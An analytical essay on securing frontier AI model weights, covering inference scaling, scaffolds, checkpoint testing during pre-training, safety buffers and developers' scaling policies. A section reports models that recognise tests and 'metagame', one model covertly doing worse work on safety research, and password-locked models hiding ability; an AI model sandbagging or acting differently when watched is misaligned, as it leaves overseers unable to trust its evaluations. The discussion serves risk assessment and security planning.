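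Tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, support both sides to some extent. They used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. That difference also reflects improvements in pre-training. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

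Businesses care about this dispute because they pay for longer thinking every time a customer asks a question. It matters less for weight security, because a thief who steals the finished model gets the benefit of the training for free and pays only for their own use. At the price RAND gave in 2024, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, an attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost under $500. A larger model would cost more to run, but a criminal group or government could still easily afford it.

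### How far longer inference can go

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much ability the usual tests miss by stopping too soon in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six leading models much larger token budgets than usual, summaries of earlier work when the text grew too long, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget that published tests typically use.

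| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the test's own scale) |

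The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the tests started with large token budgets. When AISI increased the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%. But on HealthBench, even a 600-fold increase in tokens hardly helped. A forecaster can't assume that longer inference adds the same amount in every field.

Letting a model use more tokens on a task seems to add a lot of ability in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when models could use more than 10 million tokens.

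Feedback can also improve a trained model's performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not. Real hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether they got into the target system.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that performance levels off after a certain number of inference tokens, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any token budget. To match the science score that one group of models reached with 111,300 tokens, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (The article's summary gives a higher ratio of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25.) So a thief can make up for some missing training compute by running a weaker model for longer, but cannot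 bring every model up to the level of the best one this way.

### Scaffolds still matter, by very different amounts

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds become less important as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results on a test of real software bugs. With different scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6%, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range may have narrowed partly because a model scoring above 70% has less room to improve.

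*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more controlled comparison of three scaffolds and five models on general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, more than for the weaker Anthropic models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and including them lowers it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two, which makes it harder to know what caused the gap. But even a 14-point difference would exceed the margin if the company's forecast is 10 points below the score that would require SL4.

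### What someone with stolen weights can add

Someone who steals the model can use all of these methods and also fine-tune away its refusals. Anthropic accounted for this in its 2025 policy by telling its testers to assume that theft was possible, to use versions of the model without safety training, and to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have the resources to use.

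Many groups could obtain the computing power needed. Fine-tuning with 1% of the compute of the hypothetical company's pre-training run would take 1,000 H100 chips about 22 days. With 0.01%, which was enough for some of the methods in the 2023 study, 100 chips could finish in just over two days. Reasoning training on the scale of the leading companies would cost far more and require a large supply of good training problems. A thief who takes the base model in December, rather than the finished model in March, has to do that work or accept a less capable model.

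Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers could watch how customers use a model and block dangerous improvements, which would reduce the need for a safety buffer. This works only while the model is on the developer's own servers. Someone who steals a copy can try new ways to improve it for as long as they like, including ways nobody had thought of when the developer tested the model.

Models with published weights show how much ability later methods can add. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Nine months later, *SIA* (2026) used an automated system to improve the scaffold around the model, and then the model's weights too. On a test of legal tasks, the model's score rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with scaffold changes alone and to 70.1% with both. The 13.5% starting score exaggerates the gain because it came from the system's first attempt at a scaffold. The previous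 best result on the test was 45.0%. On a programming task, changing the scaffold alone did very little, but adding weight updates cut the program's running time by more than 90%.

Stronger models can now do some of the work of improving a stolen model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found that GPT-5.4-mini improved its own results by building a scaffold, but scaffolds built by stronger models helped it more. Some of those scaffolds exploited regularities in the test, so the full gain would probably not carry over to real tasks. Still, someone with a stolen older model and legitimate access to a newer one may not need much skill to improve the stolen one.

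### When stored weights need more protection

Suppose the company finishes its model in March and it scores 60% on a test where 70% would indicate a need for SL4, so the company keeps the weights at SL3. In September, somebody publishes a new scaffold that raises the same model's score to 72%. The unchanged weights now need SL4, but the company is still securing them at SL3.

The same can happen to models the company no longer sells and to old checkpoints its researchers have kept. The company can check by retesting stored models with the new methods. It can then move them to a more secure system or delete copies that nobody needs. Neither step helps if a thief took the weights in June, because the thief can apply the new methods later. The protection in June therefore has to reflect what the model might eventually be able to do.

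Older weights may improve less than newer ones. AISI found that larger token budgets helped both, but helped newer models more. The danger from an old model can also fall if better models become free to download. A company should therefore not assume that every archive will eventually need SL4, but it does need to check whether new methods are raising a stored model's ability faster than public models are improving.

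### Anthropic's six-month clock

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic tried to account for improvements that did not exist yet. A model could stay under basic protections only if it was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The rule applied to stored models as well as released ones. If Anthropic could not protect a stored model well enough, even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights.

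Anthropic defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It added a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it past a threshold. Its staff also had to forecast informally how much new techniques would raise the test results before the next full round of tests. Anthropic acknowledged that estimating these effects was very difficult.

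The rule calling for a full assessment after six months' worth of such improvements applied to existing models as well as new ones, even if nobody had trained them further. Anthropic used calendar time because it lacked a better measure. If it had used a CEG, it would have had to decide which number to use, because the CEG differs from one test to another and the gains do not multiply.

A fixed schedule for assessments is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but methods do not improve at a steady pace. Six months with little progress still leads to an unnecessary assessment, while a discovery as large as reasoning training could come a week after the last assessment. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer could order an assessment early, which helps if the company notices the discovery in time.

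Focusing on widely accessible techniques also leaves out the most capable thieves. An intelligence agency can build custom infrastructure and may have stolen confidential methods from another AI company. ASL-3 security was not designed to stop a state that specifically targeted Anthropic, and the policy relied on further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully help such a state do harm. Those tests would have to account for methods that Anthropic might never have seen. They would also have to account for improvements made after the next assessment, because Anthropic's own copy is due for testing every six months, but a thief can keep improving a stolen one for years.

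## What can tests of a half-trained model reveal?

By late October, midway through pre-training, the hypothetical company has a checkpoint it can test in much the same way as a finished model, so it no longer has to rely only on a forecast. A high score is strong evidence that the run needs more protection, because the company will train the model further and a thief could also improve it. A half-trained model usually does worse on tests than the finished model will, so a low score is much weaker evidence that the run doesn't need more protection.

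### From checkpoint to decision

The company can test a checkpoint without stopping the run. Training continues on the main cluster while a small team works on a copy:

1. Save a checkpoint and copy it to a secure system for testing.
2. Fine-tune the copy lightly on examples of instructions and good answers. Without this step, it may respond to a question with more questions.
3. Remove refusals. The model has had no safety training yet, but it may have picked up the habit from chatbot conversations in its training data.
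4. Run automated tests in the areas that the company's capability thresholds cover, such as biology, hacking and AI research.
5. Compare the scores with those of an earlier model whose required security level the company already knows.
6. Continue the run, strengthen security while it continues, or pause it.

In 2025, Anthropic set a minimum standard for its full assessments that roughly matches steps 2 and 3. Testers had to do at least basic fine-tuning so that the model followed instructions, used tools and refused less. They also had to check that a poor result came from the model rather than a fault in the test. That check is especially useful for a checkpoint, which may give a correct answer in a format that the scoring software rejects.

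The tests in step 4 have to be automated because trials with human novices would take too long. Google keeps lightweight versions of its tests for dangerous abilities, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that a changed model is still below its thresholds. In its template for smaller developers, METR asks them to publish "early warning thresholds" for test scores. If a model scores below these thresholds, the developer is confident that it lacks a dangerous ability.

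The copy needs at least as much protection as the original checkpoint. It follows instructions and does not refuse, so a thief would have less work to do.

### Anthropic's rule for pausing a run

Anthropic's 2025 policy contained the clearest published rule for acting on a half-trained model's abilities. It required Anthropic to pause training once the new model matched, in effective compute, a model that still lacked the ASL-3 security it required. Training could resume once Anthropic had met the ASL-3 security standard and established that it was sufficient for the new model, even if the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse by customers were not yet in place.

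This rule is stricter than it may look. Suppose the hypothetical company's last model already needs SL4, which the company does not have, and the new run will use ten times as much compute over 100 days. The new model should match the last one after about ten days if the methods are unchanged, or about five if they are twice as efficient. A company that meant to follow the rule would have little reason to launch the run before SL4 was ready.

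The rule could not identify the first model to reach a dangerous level, because there would be no earlier model to compare it with, so Anthropic relied on its full assessments to do so. If Anthropic assessed a model as just below a threshold, its responsible scaling officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 was in place. Anthropic also promised to prepare its staff for possible pauses and to run exercises for them.

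Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, has no rule for monitoring pre-training. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover released models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Before its release, a half-trained model would not have to appear in a report just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

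Anthropic has kept testing models during development. It published a report called a system card with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The card describes tests of several snapshots, or versions saved at different points in training, to see how abilities related to catastrophic risk changed. Some snapshots had been through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, also has a section on testing successive versions. But the policy no longer specifies a result that would make the company pause pre-training.

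### What Google and OpenAI promise

Google may test checkpoints at any stage, but it commits more specifically to checking later versions of an already assessed model after post-training. It uses facts such as the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks to judge whether that version is materially more capable. If the increase in capability could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable, Google repeats the full assessment before releasing the new version.

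This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests after every small update. It is less useful for deciding how to protect a new model during pre-training, because it comes too late. General benchmarks could also miss an improvement confined to biology.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If a mid-run test indicated Critical ability, OpenAI would therefore need safeguards immediately. However, it says only that assessments "may" take place during development, and it sets no fixed point in pre-training for them. It has introduced automated tests that it can run more often, partly because it can now improve models without a major new training run.

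For several months before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI also gave more than 100 external testers access to snapshots from different stages of its training, according to the company's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes containing models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, the main measure for the research stage. Containment limits what a model can do to other systems, but it does not show how much protection the weights need against outside thieves.

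The EU's code of practice comes closest to a general requirement for mid-run tests, but developers that sign it choose which points in training trigger a test. They could choose few or none in pre-training if they can justify it.

### The learning rate is still high

A checkpoint is weak partly because of the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually start with a high rate, so that the model learns quickly, and lower it towards the end. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting their best values. Lowering it lets them settle, and the loss drops.

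This effect once misled scaling-law researchers. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues had used losses from partway through long runs, before the learning rate had fallen. The same models would have reached lower losses in shorter runs with a suitable schedule. Models trained on less data therefore looked worse than they were, which contributed to the mistaken advice to increase model size much faster than data.

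Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) studied the drop more directly in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. They held the learning rate constant for most of a run and lowered it only near the end. The loss then fell sharply, and the finished models did about as well as models trained with a gradually falling rate. Lowering the rate over the last 10% to 20% of the run was enough to get this result.

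Even a small difference in loss could delay a pause. On the invented curve used earlier to forecast loss, the company's last model finished with a loss of about 1.84. Suppose the high learning rate adds 0.02 to the new model's loss throughout the run. With unchanged methods, the new model should match the last one after 10% of the run, but its measured loss would not fall to 1.84 until about 28% of the run. In a 100-day run, the company would pause on day 28 when it should have paused on day 10.

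The company can correct for this by training a copy of the checkpoint a little further while lowering its learning rate. At the halfway point, a last phase lasting a tenth as long as the training so far would take about 5% of the compute for the whole run. That is a lot of compute for a test, but a shorter phase would still recover some of the difference. The company could use less compute by comparing the checkpoint with one saved at a similar stage of the last model's training.

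Developers also often save their best data for the end of pre-training, so a midway checkpoint has not learned from it. When Meta trained Llama 3, it found that a final phase with high-quality mathematics data improved the smallest model's score on school-level problems by 24%. The improvement was negligible for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. A leading developer might therefore gain less from such a final phase than experiments on small models suggest.

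The checkpoint has not been through post-training either, and reasoning training alone has improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The light fine-tuning in step 2 makes the model easier to test but provides little of this improvement.

### Testers do not bring out everything

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. It is easy to do badly, even at a company with a detailed policy. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing under its own rules and admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as best-of-N (a form of repeated sampling) and chain-of-thought (step-by-step) prompting. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

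Step-by-step prompting alone can improve performance so much that a checkpoint tested without it could look like a much smaller model.

The same review showed how frequent testing can lower the quality of each test. Anthropic finished its latest tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams wanted more time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had forced teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. In the same update, it replaced a rule that testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation with a goal of matching the effort it expected from real attackers. The new goal is better suited to weight security but harder to verify.

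*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) measured how well testers can recover a model's hidden ability. The researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability completely. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no good demonstrations.

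This is encouraging for checkpoint tests, because a small amount of fine-tuning is practical in the middle of a run. But the researchers warned that the method might be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when a model can do something better than the people testing it. A developer may also be reluctant to write good demonstrations of weapons work, and may have to use harmless substitutes.

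### Models that recognise tests

A model may also do worse on a test because it has worked out it is being tested. OpenAI has described models that reason explicitly about rewards and about wanting to "pass", and calls this behaviour metagaming. It warns that a model's good behaviour might depend on believing that someone is monitoring it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research.

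This is probably a smaller problem for a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training than for a finished model, because the checkpoint hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting good grades. Test results from later snapshots are harder to trust. If the company tests its model in October and again in February, part of any difference in scores could come from a change in how the model treats tests.

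Repeated testing creates another problem if the developer uses the results to guide training. The blogger nostalgebraist made this objection to Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour in Claude 4, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes most tests and only then releases it, the released model is bound to pass most of them. The same could happen with tests of dangerous ability. A company that saw a worrying biology score, changed the training data and got a lower score might have removed the ability, or it might only have made that test less informative. To find out, it would need tests that nobody had used during training.

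Short tests can miss problems that appear only in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. These failures were unwanted actions rather than signs of greater ability, but short automated tests could miss abilities in the same way.

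### A dangerous checkpoint is already a file

Suppose the checkpoint appears to need SL4 after the October test. The company has learned this two months earlier than it would have from the finished base model. But the checkpoint has been stored at SL3 since it was saved, and several earlier checkpoints may be almost as dangerous.

A dangerous model can go unnoticed for at most roughly the time between tests plus the time each test takes, assuming the tests detect the danger at all. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment and make the resulting decision within about a month of a model reaching the trigger. If it also started such an assessment every 30 days, a model that crossed a threshold just after one checkpoint could go unnoticed for about 60 days. With automated tests every week and results in three days, the limit would be ten days. A company can run quick tests weekly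 and reserve careful elicitation for a few checkpoints, which avoids some of the rushed work that Anthropic complained about.

A developer may then need more time to respond. Under METR's template, a developer must halt further frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an assessment that its security is adequate. Four weeks is more than a quarter of the company's 100-day run.

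OpenAI's Astra is the best public example of a test during development leading to stronger protection. OpenAI tightened the controls on Astra, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. Both delays were partly due to the Astra results and partly due to a separate security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face.

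OpenAI had added checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation by the time it released Astra in September. Encryption protects a stored checkpoint from a thief who gets the file but not the key.

The hypothetical company can prepare for a bad result by building a small, isolated storage system before the run starts. Anthropic gave a single-purpose, isolated network as an example of a temporary measure for weights that needed ASL-3 protection. If the October test gave such a result, the company could delete the checkpoints it does not need and move the rest to the isolated system within days. It could not continue the run on that system, because training needs the whole cluster, so it would have to pause the run or accept that every new checkpoint would be under-secured.

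### Acting on high and low scores

A high score can overstate the model's ability. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the test may measure book knowledge that is of little use in a laboratory. The company can check for leaks by writing new questions, and it can restrict access to the weights while it waits for the results. If the score holds up, the company should raise its security requirement without waiting for the finished model, because more training will probably increase the ability.

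A score below the threshold can also justify stronger security if the company knows how much its models usually improve after the halfway point. Suppose a score of 70% would indicate a need for SL4, and the company's last model scored 35% at the halfway point and 50% when finished.

| New model's score at the halfway point | Estimate for the finished model, with the same 15-point gain | Reasonable response |
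|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | Stay at SL3 and test again when pre-training ends |
| 45% | 60% | Stay at SL3, prepare the measures for SL4 and test more often |
| 58% | 73% | Start moving to SL4 now |
| 72% | 87% | Pause, or move to SL4 immediately if the run can continue there |

The estimates are based on a single earlier model. If the company has since found a better method of post-training, the gain could be 30 points, and the model that scored 45% in October would finish at 75%. A low score is therefore a reason to let the run continue until the next test, but if the building and machines can support SL4, the company should keep them that way at least until it has tested the finished model.

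## How large should the safety buffer be?

A model that tests just below a capability threshold may pass it before the next test, or after a thief has copied and improved it. A safety buffer allows for this by starting stronger protection below the threshold, but the developer has to decide how far below. Anthropic published a buffer of a factor of six in 2023 and dropped the figure a year later.

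### What the buffer has to cover

A buffer has to allow for growth until the next test, gains after training, and ability that the tests missed. If the developer expresses all of these as multiples of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), it can multiply them:

buffer = growth until the next test × gains after training × ability the tests missed

Suppose the hypothetical company tests its model after every fourfold rise in effective compute. Just before the next test, the model may have four times the effective compute it had at the last one. A thief who steals it then adds new scaffolds and fine-tuning, and the model performs as if its effective compute had tripled. The last test also underestimated the model, which performed like one with 1.5 times the effective compute its score indicated.

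4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

On these figures, the company should move to SL4 once its tests place the model within a factor of 18 of the threshold. It first has to convert that factor into a test score. Suppose a score of 70% would indicate a need for SL4, and the company's earlier models gained 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A factor of 18 then corresponds to about 19 points, so the company should move to SL4 at 51%. With a buffer of six, it would move at 58%.

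The company also has to avoid counting the same improvement twice. If a scaffold existed at the time of the test but the testers didn't use it, the improvement it brings counts as missed ability, while improvement from a scaffold invented later counts as a gain after training.

### From compute to months

A factor of 18 is easier to judge as a length of time. In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise threefold in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that rate:

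months = 12 × ln(buffer) / ln(9)

A buffer of 18 lasts about 16 months, and a buffer of six about 10.

| Situation | Calculation | Buffer | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration above | 4 × 3 × 1.5 | 18 | 16 |
| Tests after every twofold rise | 2 × 3 × 1.5 | 9 | 12 |
| Later gains as large as those from reasoning training | 4 × 10 × 1.5 | 60 | 22 |
| No tests during a run that raises effective compute twentyfold | 20 × 3 × 1.5 | 90 | 25 |
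| Anthropic's buffer of 2023 | | 6 | 10 |

These months are based on steady progress, but effective compute grows much faster within a single training run. If the company's 100-day run ends with 20 times the effective compute of its last model, it reaches four times that model's effective compute on day 20 and six times on day 30. With a fourfold testing interval and a sixfold buffer, the company would have ten days to finish its tests before the model could cross the threshold. Anthropic allowed itself about a month for a full assessment in 2025.

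### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

None of the four numbers in the illustration is a measurement of how fast a dangerous ability grows.

The developer chooses the testing interval, here a fourfold increase in effective compute. It can keep to that interval only if it can measure effective compute, which is an unsolved problem.

The factor of three for later gains is an assumption. Researchers have measured the gains from particular techniques on particular tests, but not how much all new techniques together add in a year to, say, a model's help with biological weapons. A theft also lengthens the period the buffer must cover, because the thief can keep improving the stolen copy. If new techniques bring a threefold gain every six months, the thief could have a 27-fold gain after 18 months.

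Developers have explained little about how they allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Google's framework 25% on this point. It called for details on which improvements Google had considered and what forecasting Google had done to make sure the buffer was wide enough. It added that reasoning models make the problem harder, because users can often raise a model's ability just by paying for more inference.

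The factor of 1.5 for missed ability is also an assumption, and it may be impossible to measure directly. A tester who finds a better method learns that the old score was too low, but not whether the new one is too. Developers can shrink this factor by testing more thoroughly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says the EU's code of practice requires methods that minimise missed ability and match what potential attackers could do. Google treats automated AI research as a special case because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that ability than it does, an assurance it lacks for weapons and hacking.

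Finally, ninefold growth is only Anthropic's example of what a baseline might look like.

If later gains are between 2 and 10 and missed ability is between 1.2 and 3, the buffer could range from about 10 to 120. The range is narrower in months, from about 12 to 26, because effective compute grows quickly. A developer can therefore conclude that it needs at least a year's warning, even if it doesn't know where its buffer should fall between 10 and 120.

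Other industries offer limited guidance on how large the buffer should be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists safety buffers among the common tools of biosafety and nuclear safety, which supports having one for AI but doesn't suggest a size. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that industries calculate acceptable thresholds differently and that no single method suits them all. It also notes that some hazards, such as a chemical spill, are tightly linked to the harm they cause, whereas the danger from AI may depend more on a model's capabilities or knowledge.

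### The rise and fall of the sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy introduced the buffer because a model could pass a dangerous level before the testers had finished. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger somewhat below that level. It chose a sixfold buffer, larger than its fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue safely during the tests.

Dividing six by four leaves a factor of only 1.5 for everything else, including growth during the tests. Anthropic also relied on it to cover abilities that testers missed. In its policy, Anthropic expected that the buffer would, in most cases, make it unnecessary to withdraw a released model that testers had underestimated.

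The buffer mostly excluded later gains. Under the same policy, a model needed ASL-3 protection if it could reach a dangerous ability with extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. This covered the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, but not ones invented later. Anthropic planned to catch those by retesting every three months, though retesting would do nothing about a stolen copy. If later gains and missed ability were together equivalent to a 4.5-fold increase (3 × 1.5) in effective compute, a sixfold buffer would leave room for only a further 1.33-fold increase, or about seven weeks of progress at the rate of ninefold a year.

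The policy also set out what to do when a test triggered and the stronger protection wasn't ready. Anthropic would pause training and find out how dangerous the model was:

- If the test had been too cautious, with a buffer of more than sixfold, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before continuing.
- If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the stronger protection was in place.
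- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had used observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

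The sixfold figure was hard to establish. To show that a test triggers sixfold below a threshold, a developer needs one model known to be at the threshold and another with a sixth of its effective compute, so that it can check whether the weaker model triggers the test. In 2024, Anthropic believed that none of its models had reached a threshold, so it had nothing to compare them with.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same month. According to the policy's changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough "to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Anthropic instead relied on informal estimates of further progress and on arguments that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

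Anthropic was right that it could not justify a factor of six. But outsiders cannot tell whether "sufficiently far" now means a factor of 20 or a factor of two. Anthropic could have published a range, with the assumptions behind it. That would have been honest about the uncertainty and still given outsiders something to check.

### Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google bases its buffer on the timing of its assessments. Each of its main thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, has a lower alert threshold to catch models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can base an alert on test scores, expert judgement or other information. It does not publish a figure for the distance between the two thresholds.

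When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan. Most plans would focus on stronger security and safeguards. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

A buffer based on expected growth can be too small if progress speeds up. Suppose a developer assesses its models every six months and expects effective compute to grow ninefold a year. That means threefold growth between assessments, so the developer sets the alert at a third of the critical level. If progress doubles in speed, which in Anthropic's example means 81-fold growth a year, a model just below the alert reaches the critical level in three months. It can then spend another three months above that level before the next assessment.

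Google says it may test more often or adjust its alerts if progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate. That would solve the problem if Google noticed the change in time, but even in hindsight, Epoch AI's analyses of the 2024 speed-up differed by about five months on when it began.

In April 2026, Google also introduced two tracked capability levels, which mark significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. The first applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The second covers models that might evade oversight. There are no tracked levels for hacking or manipulation.

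A tracked level is a poor substitute for a buffer, though reaching one can serve as a warning that the critical level is next. Google recommends no RAND security level for models that reach a tracked level, and it promises alert thresholds only for critical levels. The two levels also differ in harm, not by a set amount of time, so progress from one to the other may take two years or two months. If progress is fast enough, a model could be below both levels at one assessment and above both at the next.

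### Easier tests as a warning

A developer can also use a test that is easier than the threshold, so that a model that fails it should also lack the dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this for automated AI research. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it safe to conclude that the model had reached neither of its thresholds for such research. Once a model could do those tasks, Anthropic would start testing for the full thresholds, and it aimed to have met or nearly met the ASL-3 security standard by then.

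Warning tests cost little to run, and they let developers start preparing early. They work only if the dangerous ability depends on the easier one being tested. That may not hold, for example, if a model is bad at long software projects but still very good at inventing training methods.

When progress speeds up, models soon pass the easier tests, and developers then learn little from them. Anthropic described this problem in biology in February 2026. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

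### When nobody can rule the danger out

A developer can avoid choosing a number for the buffer by requiring itself to show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic expected that it might have to do so for a substantial period while its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

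The size of this buffer depends on how good the evidence is. A developer with good tests can let a model come fairly close to the threshold before upgrading security, while one with poor tests has to upgrade much earlier. Unlike a fixed factor of six, this gives developers a reason to improve their tests.

The rule has two weaknesses when progress is fast. The first is that it gives the developer no warning. The developer tests the model after the weights already exist, and only then learns that it can't rule out the danger. This matters little if the stronger protection is ready, but SL4 may take years to build.

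The other is that the decision ends up relying on judgement when a lot depends on it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its lower threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that month, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but a rule that relies on staff to admit uncertainty is weakest when admitting it would stop the company's work.

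### Does a large buffer put every model at the top level?

A developer that must protect a model as though it were 18 times more advanced, and cannot rule out much about models that advanced, might seem to need the highest security level for everything. Karnofsky's general worry about strict rules applies here. He thinks that people who must carry out a measure they find unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and that safety rules in general may lose support.

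The arithmetic doesn't support the strongest version of this objection. Suppose the thresholds for SL3, SL4 and SL5 are each a factor of ten apart in effective compute. With a buffer of 18, a model that has just reached the SL3 threshold needs SL4, whose threshold is a factor of 10 away, but not SL5, whose threshold is a factor of 100 away. At this spacing, the buffer raises the required level by one step for most models and by two for those just below a threshold. The objection is much stronger if the thresholds are close together. If they were only a factor of three apart, the same model would already need SL5.

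Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar limit. When Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed ASL-3, it had to adopt ASL-3 and then confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model did not need ASL-4. Uncertainty about one threshold therefore did not automatically imply uncertainty about the next. But the developer still has to rule out the higher threshold, which becomes harder as models improve.

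A developer also doesn't have to introduce every measure at the same distance from the threshold. It can restrict access to the weights within days, so an 18-fold buffer gives it plenty of time. If a secure building takes 18 months, the developer has to add that to the 16 months it already allows for, which makes 34 months in all. At ninefold growth a year, it would have to start building when the model is still a factor of almost 500 below the threshold. On the invented scale used earlier, such a model would score about 30%, hardly better than guessing on a four-choice test. The developer therefore can't use test results to decide when to build. It has to base that decision on its compute plans and forecasts, and keep the test-based buffer for measures it can introduce quickly.

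## How have developers' advance decisions turned out?

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to protect models whose abilities they could not determine. Usually they applied a stronger standard without waiting for proof that the model needed it. This went fairly well when the stronger standard already existed and was nearly ready, but worse when a model improved in a way no threshold covered or when nobody had worked out what the next standard should contain.

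### Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, its basic standard of protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model was far enough below the threshold for helping novices make biological and similar weapons. But it had improved on some related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the launch, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. It wanted the protections ready in time, and it expected to have to refine them.

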